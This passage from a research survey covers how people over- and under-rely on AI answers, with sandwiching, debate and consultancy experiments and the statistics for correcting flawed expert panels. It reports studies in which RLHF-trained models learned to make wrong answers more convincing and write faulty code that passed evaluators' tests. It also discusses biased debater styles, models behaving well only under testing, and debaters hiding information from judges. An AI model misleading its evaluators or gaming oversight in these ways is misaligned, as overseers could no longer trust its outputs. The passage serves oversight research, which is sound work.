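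They also estimated that the average human change was about 90% of the way to being acceptable, so many of the rejections probably concerned details. Because only one maintainer judged each change, METR could not calculate kappa. The 47 human changes were its main check on the maintainers' consistency.

METR divided the acceptance rate for AI changes by 68%. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, METR would report 50%. Before the adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate for the changes averaged 35 percentage points below their pass rate on automated tests. The adjustment reduced this gap to 24 points.

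This division allows for good changes that the panel rejects, but not for bad changes that it accepts. A fuller correction uses both:

estimated share of good outputs = (share of AI outputs accepted − share of known-bad items accepted) ÷ (share of known-good items accepted − share of known-bad items accepted)

Suppose a panel accepts 50% of AI outputs, 68% of items known to be good and 10% of items known to be bad, such as outputs with planted errors. The estimated share of good AI outputs is (0.50 − 0.10) ÷ (0.68 − 0.10), or 69%. Dividing 0.50 by 0.68, as METR does, would give 74%.

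The two corrections differ more for weaker models. If the panel accepts 20% of an older model's outputs, the division gives 29% and the fuller correction gives 17%. The division therefore makes the improvement from the older model to the newer one look like 44 points instead of 52.

METR did have some changes that were probably bad. The maintainers reviewed 31 AI changes that had failed the automated tests, covering 27 software issues, and METR found a valid change for only one of those issues. METR treated that case as a mistake in the tests. If the maintainers were wrong instead, they accepted a bad change for about 4% of the issues. Using 4% instead of 10% in the example gives 72%.

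The correction is very uncertain when the set of known items is small. With 47 known-good items, the panel's true acceptance rate for good work could be between about 54% and 80%. The estimate of 69% could then range from 57% to 91%, even if the other two rates were exact. With 400 known-good items, the estimate would range from about 64% to 75%.

The known items also have to resemble the AI's outputs. The projects originally accepted the human changes after discussion and revision, by the standards of the time. If today's maintainers reject old changes for outdated style, they may accept more than 68% of good AI changes, and the correction would make the AI look better than it is.

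### Correcting reliance scores

The formula estimates how many outputs are good but not which ones. That is still enough to estimate over-reliance if researchers apply it separately to the outputs that participants accepted and those they rejected. Suppose participants reviewed 200 AI outputs, and the panel has the same error rates as before:

| | Participants accepted | Participants rejected |
|---|---|---|
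| Number of outputs | 120 | 80 |
| Share the panel accepts | 60% | 35% |
| Estimated share that are good | 86% | 43% |
| Estimated good outputs | 103 | 34 |
| Estimated bad outputs | 17 | 46 |

Participants accepted 17 of the 63 bad outputs, an over-reliance rate of 27%, and rejected 34 of the 137 good ones, an under-reliance rate of 25%. If researchers had treated the panel's verdicts as correct, they would have reported 48% over-reliance and 28% under-reliance. Over-reliance would have looked nearly twice as high as it was because the panel often rejected good work.

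This calculation assumes that the panel is no more likely to accept a bad output that participants accepted than one they rejected. If a persuasive mistake fools both groups, the estimate of over-reliance will be too low.

### Panels that know less than the AI

A panel can be less accurate than the AI it is judging. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time on yes/no questions, three experts set the answer key by majority vote, and all errors are independent. The majority is right 97% of the time if each expert is right 90% of the time, but only 78% of the time if each expert is right 70% of the time. When this weaker panel disagrees with the AI, the AI is right in 84% of cases, so most of the answers marked as AI errors are correct.

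A panel may accept most familiar solutions but reject correct ones that use an unfamiliar method. Known items may not reveal this problem, because they usually come from work people already understand. Panels do not always fail this way, since experts can often check work they could not have produced. In Abouzaid and colleagues' study, one AI proof took a different approach from the human solution, and all three referees rated it essentially flawless.

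But checking takes time and depends on how clearly the answers are written. In an earlier round of the same project, the organisers found some AI solutions nearly impossible to vet, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department. Researchers should give the panel much more time than participants had, and record how long each verdict took.

If panel members use the model under study, the answer key may repeat its mistakes. Other models are not fully independent either. By Kim and colleagues' measure, the criticisms made by two AI reviewers overlapped by 21%, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports that Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and a coding tool running GPT-6 Astra reviewed a number theory paper over 12 rounds without finding an error. A checking system from Liu's own group, in which one agent proposes errors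 and another tests them, then found one.

AI can also make a weak check look like a strong one. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) describes using a language model to compare recorded results with the published answers, and makes clear that this was not a review of the proofs. Such a comparison can miss a false step in a proof that reaches the right conclusion.

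A safer procedure is to record each expert's unaided verdict, then show them criticisms from a different model and ask them to check each one before giving a final verdict. Researchers use the same sequence with participants, who answer, see advice, and then answer again. If researchers already know the quality of some of the outputs, they can measure whether the experts themselves rely on AI appropriately.

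### Computer-checked proofs

In mathematics, a computer can take over part of the panel's work. Proofs written in the language Lean are precise enough for a small, trusted program to check every step. If the check succeeds, the formal statement follows from the definitions and assumptions in the file, however long the proof is, and nobody has to rely on an expert to catch every gap. Liu reports that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026 came as a Lean file of about 17 million lines. No panel could read it all, but specialists can read the statement and the definitions it depends on.

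People still have to decide whether the formal statement means what it should. For example, any theorem about whole numbers that are both even and odd is easy to prove, because no such numbers exist, but real mismatches are harder to spot. Liu describes a dispute over whether the formal statement in OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow under an outside force, matches the informal one. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report that 42% of the 372 results OpenAI released in October 2026 came with a complete Lean certificate. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

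Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between the statement that Lean checked, the theorem in the paper, and the achievement described in the announcement. Specialists have to compare the checked statement with the theorem. Lean cannot establish whether a result is new, important or properly credited, so that requires a further judgement.

Automated tests for code leave much more to human judgement. METR found that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests, even after its adjustment. Some of those changes failed to fix the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written.

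With a Lean certificate, the panel only has to compare two statements. One specialist can translate the formal statement back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the original problem, and another can then check whether the translation means the same thing as the original.

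## Testing oversight where only the experimenters know the answer

Convening a panel is slow, and its verdicts may be wrong. Experimenters can avoid both problems by choosing questions whose answers they know and hiding those answers from the participants. The participants then face the same difficulty as anyone supervising a more knowledgeable model, but the experimenters can see who is right.

### Sandwiching

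Ajeya Cotra proposed this sandwiching design for AI alignment research in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Sandwiching means that the model's ability lies between the participants' and the experts'. Cotra's main example was health advice from GPT-3, an early language model whose training data included a great deal of medical knowledge alongside uninformed posts. People without medical training would try to get good advice from it without doctors' help, and doctors would then judge the result.

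A version for measuring reliance has five steps:

1. Choose questions with answers that the experimenters trust.
2. Confirm that participants do badly on them alone, and that the model does better but still makes mistakes.
3. Give participants the model and a way of using it, such as free conversation or a list of checks.
4. Collect their final answers, with a confidence level for each.
5. Compare their accuracy with that of people alone, the model alone and experts.

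The experts' knowledge must not reach the participants during the experiment, even through the model's training data, because nobody could supply it when supervising a model that outperforms every expert. Participants don't have to lack the skill to do the task, though. A reader of Cotra's post suggested recruiting skilled people and giving them too little time or withholding relevant facts.

### The first demonstration

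Bowman and colleagues ran the first experiment of this kind in 2022, using a language model with 52 billion parameters. One group answered exam questions from MMLU. Another answered reading-comprehension questions from QuALITY about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with only five minutes for each question. Participants could ask the model anything and restart the conversation whenever they liked. They could only talk to the model, whereas Cotra had also imagined letting participants retrain it until they were satisfied.

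| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| The model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, voting by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model scored higher than they or the model did alone, but the results come from only eight people. Bowman and colleagues recruited ten and excluded one from each group because those two scored 84% and 89% alone, already outperforming the model. The exclusions preserved the sandwiching design, which requires participants who are less capable than the model at the task, but they also made it harder to notice people whom the model didn't help.

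The experimenters also revealed the right answer after each question, which would be impossible when supervising a model on questions whose answers nobody knows. This gave participants a chance to learn when to trust the model, although their accuracy improved by only 0.7% on average from the first half of the work to the second.

Participants were also overconfident. When the vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, the answer was right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. This matters even though average accuracy improved, because a supervisor has to know when an answer is safe to use. Bowman and colleagues concluded that their method was not strong enough for high-stakes use.

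### When a human check helps

The deference baseline is the model's own score, which a person could match by accepting every answer. Anyone who scores below it has made the results worse by checking.

For yes/no questions, three numbers determine whether a check helps:

- a = the share of questions the AI gets right
- c = the share of the AI's errors that the person catches and overrules
- f = the share of the AI's right answers that the person overrules

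On a yes/no question, overruling a wrong answer always produces the right one, and overruling a right answer always produces a wrong one. The person's final accuracy is therefore:

final accuracy = a × (1 − f) + (1 − a) × c

Subtracting the deference baseline, a, leaves (1 − a) × c − a × f. The check improves accuracy only if:

c × (1 − a) > f × a

The share of AI errors the overseer catches, multiplied by the AI's error rate, must exceed the share of right answers the overseer overrules, multiplied by the AI's accuracy.

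A person reviewing a model that is right 95% of the time might catch 40% of its errors but overrule 3% of its right answers. Out of 10,000 questions, the person would correct 200 of the model's 500 errors and overrule 285 of its 9,500 right answers. The final accuracy would be 94.15%, lower than the 95% from always accepting the model's answers. To break even, the person could overrule no more than 2.1% of the right answers.

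The same person would be useful with a weaker model:

| AI accuracy | Accuracy after the person's check | Change | Break-even ratio of c to f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 79.9% | +9.9 points | 2.3 |
| 90% | 91.3% | +1.3 points | 9 |
| 95% | 94.15% | −0.85 points | 19 |
| 99% | 96.4% | −2.6 points | 99 |

This person's catch rate of 40% and false-alarm rate of 3% give a ratio of 13.3, which is enough to improve on any AI that is right less than about 93% of the time. On yes/no questions, the EduPanel experts, with rates of 44% and 10%, would improve only on an AI that is right less than about 81% of the time.

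The baseline depends on which questions the experimenters choose. If they select questions so that the AI is right only half the time, the person in the example raises accuracy from 50% to 68.5%. If the AI is right 95% of the time in its usual work, the same behaviour would lower accuracy there. Researchers should apply the rule using the AI's accuracy in the setting they care about. People may also change how often they object when errors become rarer.

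With more than two possible answers, a person who catches an error may still replace it with another wrong answer. If the person in the example picks the right replacement only half the time, they lower the model's accuracy from 90% to 89.3%, whereas on yes/no questions they would have raised it.

Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. Suppose the task is to approve or reject code, and accepting a faulty change does ten times as much harm as rejecting a sound one. With the 95%-accurate model, the person stops 200 faulty changes and wrongly rejects 285 sound ones, so the check is worthwhile unless the time spent reviewing outweighs the net reduction in harm.

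### Why Bowman's participants did well

A person can beat the deference baseline without being good at judging the model's answers. Recchia and colleagues (AAAI 2026) obtained the records of the 2022 experiment to find out how participants had beaten it. On MMLU, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages before giving a right answer and 5.6 before giving a wrong one. They were most accurate when they did not consult the model at all. The same pattern appeared in unpublished data from a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model.

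Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they did not. A rough calculation shows how much this could achieve. MMLU questions have four options, so someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 57%, as the participants did alone. If they instead accept the model's answer whenever they don't know, and the model is right on 57% of those questions, they will score:

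0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 = 75%

That is almost exactly what the participants scored with the model's help, and the strategy requires no ability to spot the model's mistakes. So when a person and a model together outscore either one alone, that is weak evidence of skilled supervision. The calculation does not prove that the participants worked this way. Questions people can't answer may also be harder for the model, and long conversations may just be a sign of hard questions. The strategy also stops working as models improve, because fewer questions remain that the person can answer and the model can't.

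The QuALITY results are harder to explain this way, because nobody could know the stories in advance and Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and accuracy on those questions. Participants told Bowman and colleagues that they had asked the model for quotes and then searched for them in the story. That is closer to real supervision, since they could check the model's answers against the text.

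### Two experiments on questions people did not know

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions whose answers participants were unlikely to know. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban (an invented language), and each had two possible answers.

In the first, 192 people each answered four questions, once alone and again after talking to GPT-3.5. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three of each person's four. Participants scored 55% alone and 71% with the model, a large improvement but significantly below the 75% they would have scored by always deferring to the model.

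Participants ended up right on 72 of the 192 questions that the model got wrong, a catch rate of 37.5%. Their total score implies that they ended up wrong on about 18% of the questions it got right. The break-even rule multiplies the first rate by the model's error rate and the second by its accuracy. Compared with the model's own score, participants gained 9 points on the questions it got wrong and lost 13 on the questions it got right.

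Even the catch rate overstates how well people caught the model's errors. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had given the wrong answer beforehand but supported the right one during the conversation, so people had nothing to overrule. In another 40, people got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from several lines of questioning, or did both. The other 12 included slips and lucky guesses.

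Half the participants had first read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. Reading them had no significant effect on overall accuracy, but these participants did better than the other half on the questions the model had got wrong.

In the second experiment, people had much more time and could check facts. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each one, they gave a probability before reading an answer written by GPT-4, after reading it, and again after researching the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI. They knew the AI was right most of the time but not always, and its actual accuracy was again 75%. Half also received a list of questions, written by the same model, to guide their research.

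People with the list scored 73% and people without it 74%, so neither group did better than they would have by always accepting the AI's answers. Specialists thought that only 39% of the questions suggested when the AI was wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Another ten people, who had web search but never saw the AI's answers, also scored 73%. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, better than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, but a group of ten is too small to show that seeing the answers lowered people's scores.

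Most worryingly, participants were more confident in the AI's answer after doing their research than before, even when that answer was wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes.

It can be reasonable to become more confident in an AI's answer after a search that finds no contrary evidence. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time, and a search finds contrary evidence for 30% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. Someone who finds none should raise their confidence in the answer from 75% to about 80%, and someone who finds some should lower it to about 33%. Average confidence in the wrong answers should therefore fall from 75% to about 66%.

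In the experiment, participants' average confidence in the AI's wrong answers rose after they investigated. They may have been too unsure of the AI to begin with, but they probably also read too much into finding nothing wrong. Their research still helped somewhat, since their confidence rose more when the AI was right. Any study that lets people investigate can run the same test by recording how likely they think the AI is to be right, before and after they investigate, and checking whether their average confidence in its wrong answers falls.

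### Tests with newer models

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are long out of date, but the supervisor's job is no easier with newer models, because under the break-even rule a non-expert can add less to the answers of a more accurate model.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested GPT-5-mini and more than 420 members of the public on questions about general knowledge, long documents, factual claims and deception. In the main analysis of 952 questions, the AI was right on 68.9% and the people's majority answer was right on 49.9%. The researchers then used the human answer only where the AI seemed unsure. The best version of this rule was right on 69.3%, barely better than always using the AI's answer.

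People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions, so always choosing whichever was right would have given about 78% accuracy. The rule missed most of that gain because the AI was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. On the 122 low-confidence questions, seeing the AI's two leading answers raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. Specialists might have added more, and a different model's confidence might have matched its accuracy more closely.

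People benefit more when they can check an answer against a source. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) asked 66 law students to check whether debt-collection cases met legal requirements. An AI assistant made a recommendation on each requirement and cited the supporting passages in the court files. Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than students without it. The gains were largest on requirements that involved searching through many documents.

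Trained research assistants produced the answer key, spending about 14 minutes on each case, with a majority of three deciding each requirement. The comparison with unaided students shows that the AI helped the reviewers. Showing that the reviewers also improved on the AI requires comparing them with the AI working alone.

Sandwiching can also test whether people get what they want from an AI when they can't describe it well. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) applied it to planning a website in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*. The hidden answer was a detailed list of requirements based on a real site. The user began with a vague request, and the AI asked multiple-choice questions, each about one small part of the design. With GPT-5, the resulting plan met 67% of the requirements, compared with 50% after an ordinary conversation. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 55% and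 36%.

In the main experiment, however, language models played both the users and the judge. The earlier attempt to repeat the Rel-A.I. experiment shows how badly simulated users can misrepresent human reliance. Zhou and colleagues compared their simulated users with some real ones and had people judge a few finished websites, but the size of the improvement for real non-experts is still uncertain.

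### How reliance errors enter training

When a person accepts a wrong answer at work, the result is one bad decision. When developers use people's verdicts to train a model, the same mistake also affects the answers it gives later. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, has three steps:

1. People judge a sample of the model's answers.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements.
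3. They train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

The training therefore rewards approval, which is only partly a measure of correctness. In the notation used earlier for faulty answer keys, where h1 and h0 are the shares of right and wrong answers that people accept:

approval = a × h1 + (1 − a) × h0

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and evaluators accept 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. They then accept 64% of its answers overall, and a quarter of those are wrong. Training that rewards acceptance can raise the overall rate to 74% either by making the model right 85% of the time or by leaving accuracy at 60% and making wrong answers convincing enough that evaluators accept 65% of them.

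Evaluators' random mistakes do less damage to training than consistent ones. If evaluators approve 5% of wrong answers at random, the reward model has no pattern to learn from. But if they regularly approve wrong answers that cite precise statistics, it will learn to reward precise statistics. Under-reliance can also affect training, because if evaluators reject correct solutions whose method looks strange, the model learns to avoid that method.

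Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure this effect. They trained small models, with 7 billion parameters, to answer questions about QuALITY stories and to write short programs. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, or ten minutes to judge and test each program. They did not know whether it came from the model before or after RLHF. The researchers held the correct answers and calculated how often people accepted wrong ones:

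| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, human judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general human preferences between chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while correctness barely improved. The trained models made up more convincing evidence for wrong answers about the stories. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In the programming task, Wen and colleagues rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests available, instead of having people give the reward, because they had seen that evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests.

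Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. After correcting the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claim. In a discussion of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a reader reports that Wen defends the set-up as realistic, but the reader disagrees.

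The figures in the table are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary training misleads people, but they do show that people's approval of a model can rise while its accuracy stays the same. In a forum version of their review, *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, the critics agree that optimising for human feedback clearly creates incentives to mislead people.

Developers can use a sandwiching experiment to test whether training makes a model's wrong answers more misleading. They keep a set of questions with known answers out of training, and ask similar evaluators to judge the model's answers before and after training. Like Wen and colleagues, they should compare acceptance on questions that the model got wrong both times. If they compared all wrong answers instead, acceptance could rise because training had corrected the obvious errors and left the subtle ones,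 even if no answer had become more misleading.

### From checkable questions to uncheckable ones

Sandwiching requires someone who knows the answer, but the aim is to supervise models when nobody does. Cotra argues that if a method works in several subjects, and for people at several levels of ability, without drawing on expert knowledge, there is no particular reason for it to fail when a model goes from slightly worse than the best experts to slightly better.

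The argument depends on why the method worked. Participants who succeed because they already know some of the answers will lose that advantage as the model's knowledge grows. Recchia and colleagues warn that catching contradictions will fail against a model whose mistakes are consistent with each other, or one that deliberately conceals them. Checking quotes against a story or a court file depends less on the model's weaknesses, so it should work with a more capable model as long as the source is reliable and contains the answer. It can't be used to judge whether a new training method makes models more honest, because no document contains that answer.

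Questions with known answers may also be unusually easy to supervise. Bowman and colleagues point out that multiple-choice questions are common on the web, so their model already had some training on the task. A participant searching online is more likely to find useful evidence about a settled question than about an open one.

Some readers of Cotra's post doubted that the approach would solve the hardest part of the problem. One compared it to a business owner relying on a lawyer to draw up a contract. Even after centuries of practice, the reader argued, an owner who knows the business and a lawyer who knows the law usually produce a worse contract than an owner with legal expertise would. Another warned that people can get something that looks good to them but isn't. Cotra agreed that this was a major problem, and accepted that sandwiching was not designed to catch a model that behaves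 well during tests and badly afterwards.

Researchers can reduce how far they must extrapolate to uncheckable questions by repeating an experiment with the same kind of participants and increasingly capable models. They should report the catch rate and the false-alarm rate each time, because the gain over deference can shrink just because the AI makes fewer errors. Suppose people catch 40% of errors and overrule 3% of right answers when the model is 80% accurate, but catch 30% and overrule 1% when it is 95% accurate. Their gain falls from 5.6 points to 0.55, but the ratio of the catch rate to the false-alarm rate rises from 13 to 30, well above the 19 needed to break even at 95% accuracy. If the ratio had stayed at 13, the method would already make answers less accurate than deference at that level, and researchers would have no reason to trust it with a better model.

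Evidence from real use would help, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods of this kind in production.

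## Debate between AI systems as help for a human judge

In Recchia and colleagues' experiments, people who researched an AI's answer often became more confident in it because they found no evidence against it. Debate gives the search for such evidence to a second AI. The two AIs argue in front of a person who knows less than they do, and the person decides which one is right.

### Why the truth might have an advantage

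*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models through debate. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the model that gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, models that learn to win will learn to tell the truth, because an opponent would expose falsehoods.

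Counting prime numbers shows how debate could help a judge. Suppose a debater says there are 175 primes between 1 and 1,024, when there are 172, and the judge has no time to count them. The opponent can ask for a separate count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too. The opponent picks a wrong one, and the debater has to split that half again. After ten splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge only needs to check whether it is prime. An honest debater would pass this check because its counts would be correct at every split.

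Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect debaters, a judge who can check only short steps could settle any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. But human judges are less dependable than an algorithm. Irving and colleagues worry that people may reject a sound argument because its conclusion conflicts with their beliefs, and therefore call for experiments with human judges.

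### Measuring reliance in a debate

A debate experiment doubles as a reliance experiment if judges answer the question before the debate and again afterwards. Good arguments should move people who start wrong without moving people who start right, which gives two rates to measure:

- correction rate = people who move from wrong to right ÷ people who start wrong
- loss rate = people who move from right to wrong ÷ people who start right

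These measures resemble Schemmer and colleagues' ratios, except that each judge hears right and wrong advice together. They are more informative than the change in accuracy, because accuracy can rise even when the arguments don't help judges tell true from false. Suppose 40 of 100 judges start with the right answer, and the debate makes half of those who were right and half of those who were wrong switch at random. Twenty judges lose the right answer and 30 gain it, so accuracy rises from 40% to 50%.

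*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi, et al., 2023) tested judges on questions about stories they could not read. The debaters were humans, most of them experienced, who had the full text and could reveal short quotes from it. In each debate, one argued for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. Judges gave probabilities before the debate and after every round, and they ended up right 84% of the time. But in 91% of debates, the judge's starting probability was between 45% and 55%. The experiment therefore shows that debate can inform people who have no opinion. Correcting people who hold a mistaken one may be harder.

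### Consultancy

Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for one answer. They randomly assigned the adviser the right answer half the time. A judge who always agreed with the adviser would therefore score 50%, and any accuracy above that has to come from telling good advice from bad. Judges scored 74% with consultancy and 84% with debate. Advisers who argued for the wrong answer deceived them 40% of the time. In about half of their mistakes, the judges had failed to get the key evidence from the adviser, which an opponent in a debate could have quoted.

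*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that ordinary use of AI has the same structure. But Michael and colleagues chose sides at random to represent a worst case, whereas a good model is right far more than half the time. Their ten-point gap therefore does not show how much debate would help with a real assistant.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If judges were right 74% of the time overall and 60% of the time with dishonest advisers, they must have been right about 88% of the time with honest ones. With an adviser who is right 95% of the time, the same judges would score:

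0.95 × 88% + 0.05 × 60% = 87%

That is slightly better than the 84% they scored with debate, but worse than the 95% they would get by always agreeing. Judges who knew the adviser's record would probably agree more often, and so score higher than 87%.

Randomly assigning the adviser an answer to defend also makes its wrong advice different from the mistakes it would make on its own. With GPT-4 as the adviser, judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it defended the right one. It argued badly for answers it would not have chosen. A model may be more convincing when its wrong answer is one it chose itself.

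Researchers can avoid this by letting the adviser choose its own side. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) tested this with AI judges. The judges did slightly better with consultancy than with debate when the stronger model chose the right answer, and much worse when it chose the wrong one. Reporting the two cases separately lets readers weight them by how often the model they plan to use is right.

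### Can debate correct a wrong belief?

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited judges who already leaned towards one view of the topic. They chose ten technical topics, including supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and the 3D printing of organs, and wrote ten narrower questions on each. Participants first said which of two general statements they believed, for example that someone had or had not built an aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. The researchers kept roughly equal numbers of people with right and wrong general beliefs.

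Each person then chose between two specific statements and gave a confidence level. In one pair, the first statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the second was that it only funded research into them before losing interest. People in the debate group read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns each of up to 100 words, and answered again. People in the consultancy group questioned a single copy, which defended an assigned answer. Nobody was allowed to look anything up. The whole study, including versions with group discussion, collected 507 human judgements.

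| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right beforehand | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Correction rate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Loss rate | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Right afterwards | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Average confidence | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 |

The improvement with debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028). The low starting point cannot explain it, because the correction rate was three times the loss rate, and random switching would have made them equal. Consultancy changed more minds than debate did, but about equally in both directions, as expected if people tended to follow the adviser whichever side it was on. Consultancy also raised confidence the most.

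Even so, 57.6% accuracy is far too low for dependable oversight. If developers used these verdicts to train a model, they would reward the wrong answer about 42 times in 100. With only 92 people, the true figure could be between about 47% and 67%, a range that includes chance (50%). People who began with the wrong general belief improved from 20% to 44%, so most of them were still wrong after the debate. Some apparent mistakes may be errors in the answer key, since the researchers wrote the statements from published sources and no specialist checked them.

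The weaker models that Carro and colleagues tested as judges were right about 80% of the time before they saw any debate. A person who simply accepted one of their answers would usually have done better than a person who read a debate between two copies of a stronger model. Debate is meant for cases in which nobody can assume that the model is honest, but on these questions, deferring to a weaker model would have raised people's accuracy by more than 20 points.

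Acting only on confident judgements improves accuracy somewhat. Carro and colleagues pooled the judgements people made after debates but before any discussion, and found that 61% were right. Of those made with at least 85% confidence, 75% were right. A supervisor using that threshold would still be wrong on a quarter of the judgements they acted on, and would have none to act on for 72% of the questions.

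### Votes and discussions

After collecting the data, Carro and colleagues also put people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted their votes. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. With votes weighted by confidence, accuracy was 45.8% before the debate and 65.3% afterwards, the highest figure in the human experiments.

Voting helps about as much as simple probability predicts. If three people are each right 58% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority will be right about 62% of the time. Reaching 90% would take roughly 60 such people per question. Even that estimate is optimistic, because people who read the same misleading argument are likely to make the same mistake.

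When groups of two to four people read a debate and then discussed the question for up to ten minutes, their accuracy did not improve (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after), but their confidence rose from 66 to 71. When people discussed the question with two AI models instead, accuracy rose by about three points, which could easily be chance.

### When style sways the judge

A debater can also win by exploiting the judge's biases. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with detective stories, using each story's own solution as the correct answer. Two AI debaters accused different suspects, one guilty and one innocent. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches in a style meant to exploit a known bias, such as the tendency to trust longer or more technical-sounding arguments. They applied each style equally often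 to the true side and the false side, and told the models not to invent facts. Each participant judged one of 68 debates, and the analysis covered 369 people.

The side with the rewritten speeches gained 8.6 percentage points on average, with a plausible range of 2.9 to 14.2. If judges would otherwise pick the culprit half the time, they would do so about 59% of the time when the truthful debater had the rewritten speeches and about 41% when the dishonest one did. Averaged over the two cases, accuracy would stay at 50%, so a study that reported only average accuracy would miss the effect.

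All four styles had effects in the same direction, but none was statistically significant by itself. Only 30% of people could say afterwards which side had used a biased style. Those who could were less likely to have chosen that side (48%, against 63% of the others), although this does not prove that noticing the style protected them.

The effect in the experiment is probably larger than an average attempt at persuasion would achieve, because Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way. They also told the models which styles to use, so the results do not show that models would learn such tactics in training, although training that rewards winning would favour any tactic that works.

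People were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. Overall accuracy was only about 52%. Speaking order may not fully explain the difference, because the truthful side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, and one pair may have been easier. Future studies should reverse the order within each story.

A debater can influence a judge without affecting the verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* uses a mathematical model to show that a debater can keep winning while choosing statements that also convey information about some other matter. To check for this, researchers would have to ask judges about more than the question under debate.

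### AI models as judges

Training a model takes many human judgements, which are slow and expensive to collect. Irving and colleagues therefore suggested training a reward model on human verdicts and checking it by showing the same debates to people. Many researchers now use a weaker model as the judge instead of collecting human verdicts.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a weak judge could tell when a stronger model's answer deserved a reward. The tasks were programming problems and visual logic puzzles, which a computer can mark. One copy of the stronger model proposed an answer and argued for it. Another copy acted as critic and could agree or disagree, so neither copy had to defend an assigned position. The consultancy version had no critic.

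The researchers scored judges on macro-F1, which averages how well they identify right answers and how well they identify wrong ones. Adding a critic raised this score by 14 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models, though in one pair the gain fell to 7 points with simpler instructions. In those three pairs, the judge approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. This is a reduction in over-reliance, though the judge was a model standing in for a person. The other two pairs showed no benefit.

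The critic helped only in pairs where it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its objections instead of summarising them. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed from one unsuccessful pair, the judge had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of those given without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those given with one. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. Later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave almost all the benefit with less computation.

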